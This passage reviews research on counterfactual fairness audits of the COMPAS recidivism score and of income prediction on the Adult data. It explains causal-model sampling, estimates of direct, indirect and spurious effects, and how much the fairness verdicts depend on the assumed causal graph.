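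They reduced every variable to two values. Defendants were African-American or not, under or over 30, and female or male. The charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, the number of prior offences was at most two or more than two, and the score was at most 5 or above 5. Their method can handle more values, but using only two kept the computation manageable. This simplification also treats someone with three prior offences the same as someone with twenty.

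Instead of solving for the extremes, the method draws a large sample of causal models that fit the data. Rho and colleagues prove that a latent variable never needs more than a certain number of states, which is 17 for a graph with four yes-or-no variables. Each round of the sampling has four steps:

1. Draw a hidden state for every defendant that is compatible with that defendant's record.
2. Choose functions that turn the hidden states into the recorded values.
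3. Count how often each hidden state occurs and use the counts to draw a new distribution of states.
4. Compute the effects in the resulting model.

They discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 cases, these intervals contained the true effects. But unlike the bounds from a linear programme, the intervals can exclude values that fit the data as well as those they include. When the data do not determine an effect, the interval also depends on how the method randomly samples models.

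They built the graph by running Fast Causal Inference, a discovery algorithm that allows for latent variables, and then applying background knowledge, such as ruling out arrows from prior offences to race. The final graph has no directed path from race to the score, so hidden common causes account for the whole link between them. Sex affects the score only indirectly, and age can affect it both directly and indirectly.

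The table gives the effects in percentage points on the chance of a high score. They refer to being African-American, over 30 or male.

| Characteristic | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct and indirect effects are zero because of the graph's structure and are not estimates. In this graph, changing a defendant's race would change nothing else, so the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet about 49% of African-American defendants had a high score, compared with 23.5% of the others. The spurious effect therefore has to equal this gap, which anyone can calculate from the records without a causal model. The interval around the spurious effect reflects only sampling uncertainty.

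Rho and colleagues describe the result as the increase in risk score that other defendants would have seen if they had been African-American. But their graph implies that those defendants' scores would not have changed. The spurious effect measures a difference between two groups of people, rather than how the same people's scores would change if their race were different.

They still consider the gap unfair. The hidden common cause might be where a defendant lives, and a tool that infers this from other information could discriminate through it, as in redlining. Counterfactual fairness would not detect such discrimination because changing a defendant's race in the model would not change where the defendant lives.

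The favourable verdict depends heavily on the arrows missing from the COMPAS graph. Rho and colleagues introduce their method with a different graph, which has an arrow from race to prior criminal record because judges may treat the same act more strictly when the defendant is Black. If that arrow belongs in the COMPAS graph too, part of the 25-point gap could be an indirect effect of race, and the score could fail the test. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm might have produced a different graph.

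The paper reports the direct effect of age from two baselines. Its table gives 3.3 to 45.1 points for making people over 30 younger, while its text gives −23.5 to 0.1 points for making young people older. Both ranges suggest that being older lowers the score, but only the second includes zero. The table above reverses the sign of the first range so that the three effects add up to the gap.

The indirect effect of age is less clear, and even its sign is in doubt. The paper's table shows a negative effect, but the text describes it as centred on zero. A separate estimate of the effect through prior offences is positive, at 5.1 to 24.3 points. These figures may describe different groups of defendants, but they are hard to reconcile. For sex, both estimated intervals include zero, and the sampling seems to have converged less well than for race or age.

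### When the graph is uncertain

Most of these methods assume a single known graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues extend the bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu to cases where several graphs fit the data. The bounds depend on which variables descend from the sensitive one, so an analyst needs to check only the possible sets of descendants instead of every graph.

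Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measure how much the fairness verdict depends on the choice of graph. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect all the graphs that fit. For each graph, they fit a causal model, change everyone's sensitive characteristic, and count how many predictions switch. Their measure is the spread of these counts across the graphs.

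Their COMPAS results contrast with those of Rho and colleagues, who trained their own models to predict reoffending from the same kind of records, without using race. Rho and colleagues assumed that there are no latent variables and that race, age and sex cannot be effects of anything else. Under these assumptions, any remaining link between race and prior offences has to run from race to the offences. When they changed white defendants' race to Black, between 27% and 42% of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend switched, depending on the type of model. The two studies examine different predictions, but they also differ on the link between race and criminal history, which the first attributes to the hidden causes that Rho and colleagues rule out.

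On the Adult data, Valério and colleagues tested models that predict high income without using sex. When the discovery algorithm could draw arrows in any direction, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. They then required age, race, sex and native country to come before variables such as education, occupation and marital status. With this constraint, the audit estimated that more of the men predicted to have high incomes would have lost that prediction had they been women, and the range of estimates across graphs narrowed. The audit now indicated, with high confidence, that the models were unfair to women.

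Yet the graphs themselves differed more after this change. On a scale from 0 (they agree on every arrow) to 1 (they are evenly split), disagreement rose from 0.50 to 0.67. Valério and colleagues explain that the algorithm had previously drawn unrealistic arrows consistently. Once they banned those arrows, it was less consistent about which plausible ones it drew, but the remaining graphs mostly led to the same verdict.

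The narrow range does not test the assumption that nothing is hidden, because every graph in the collection makes it.
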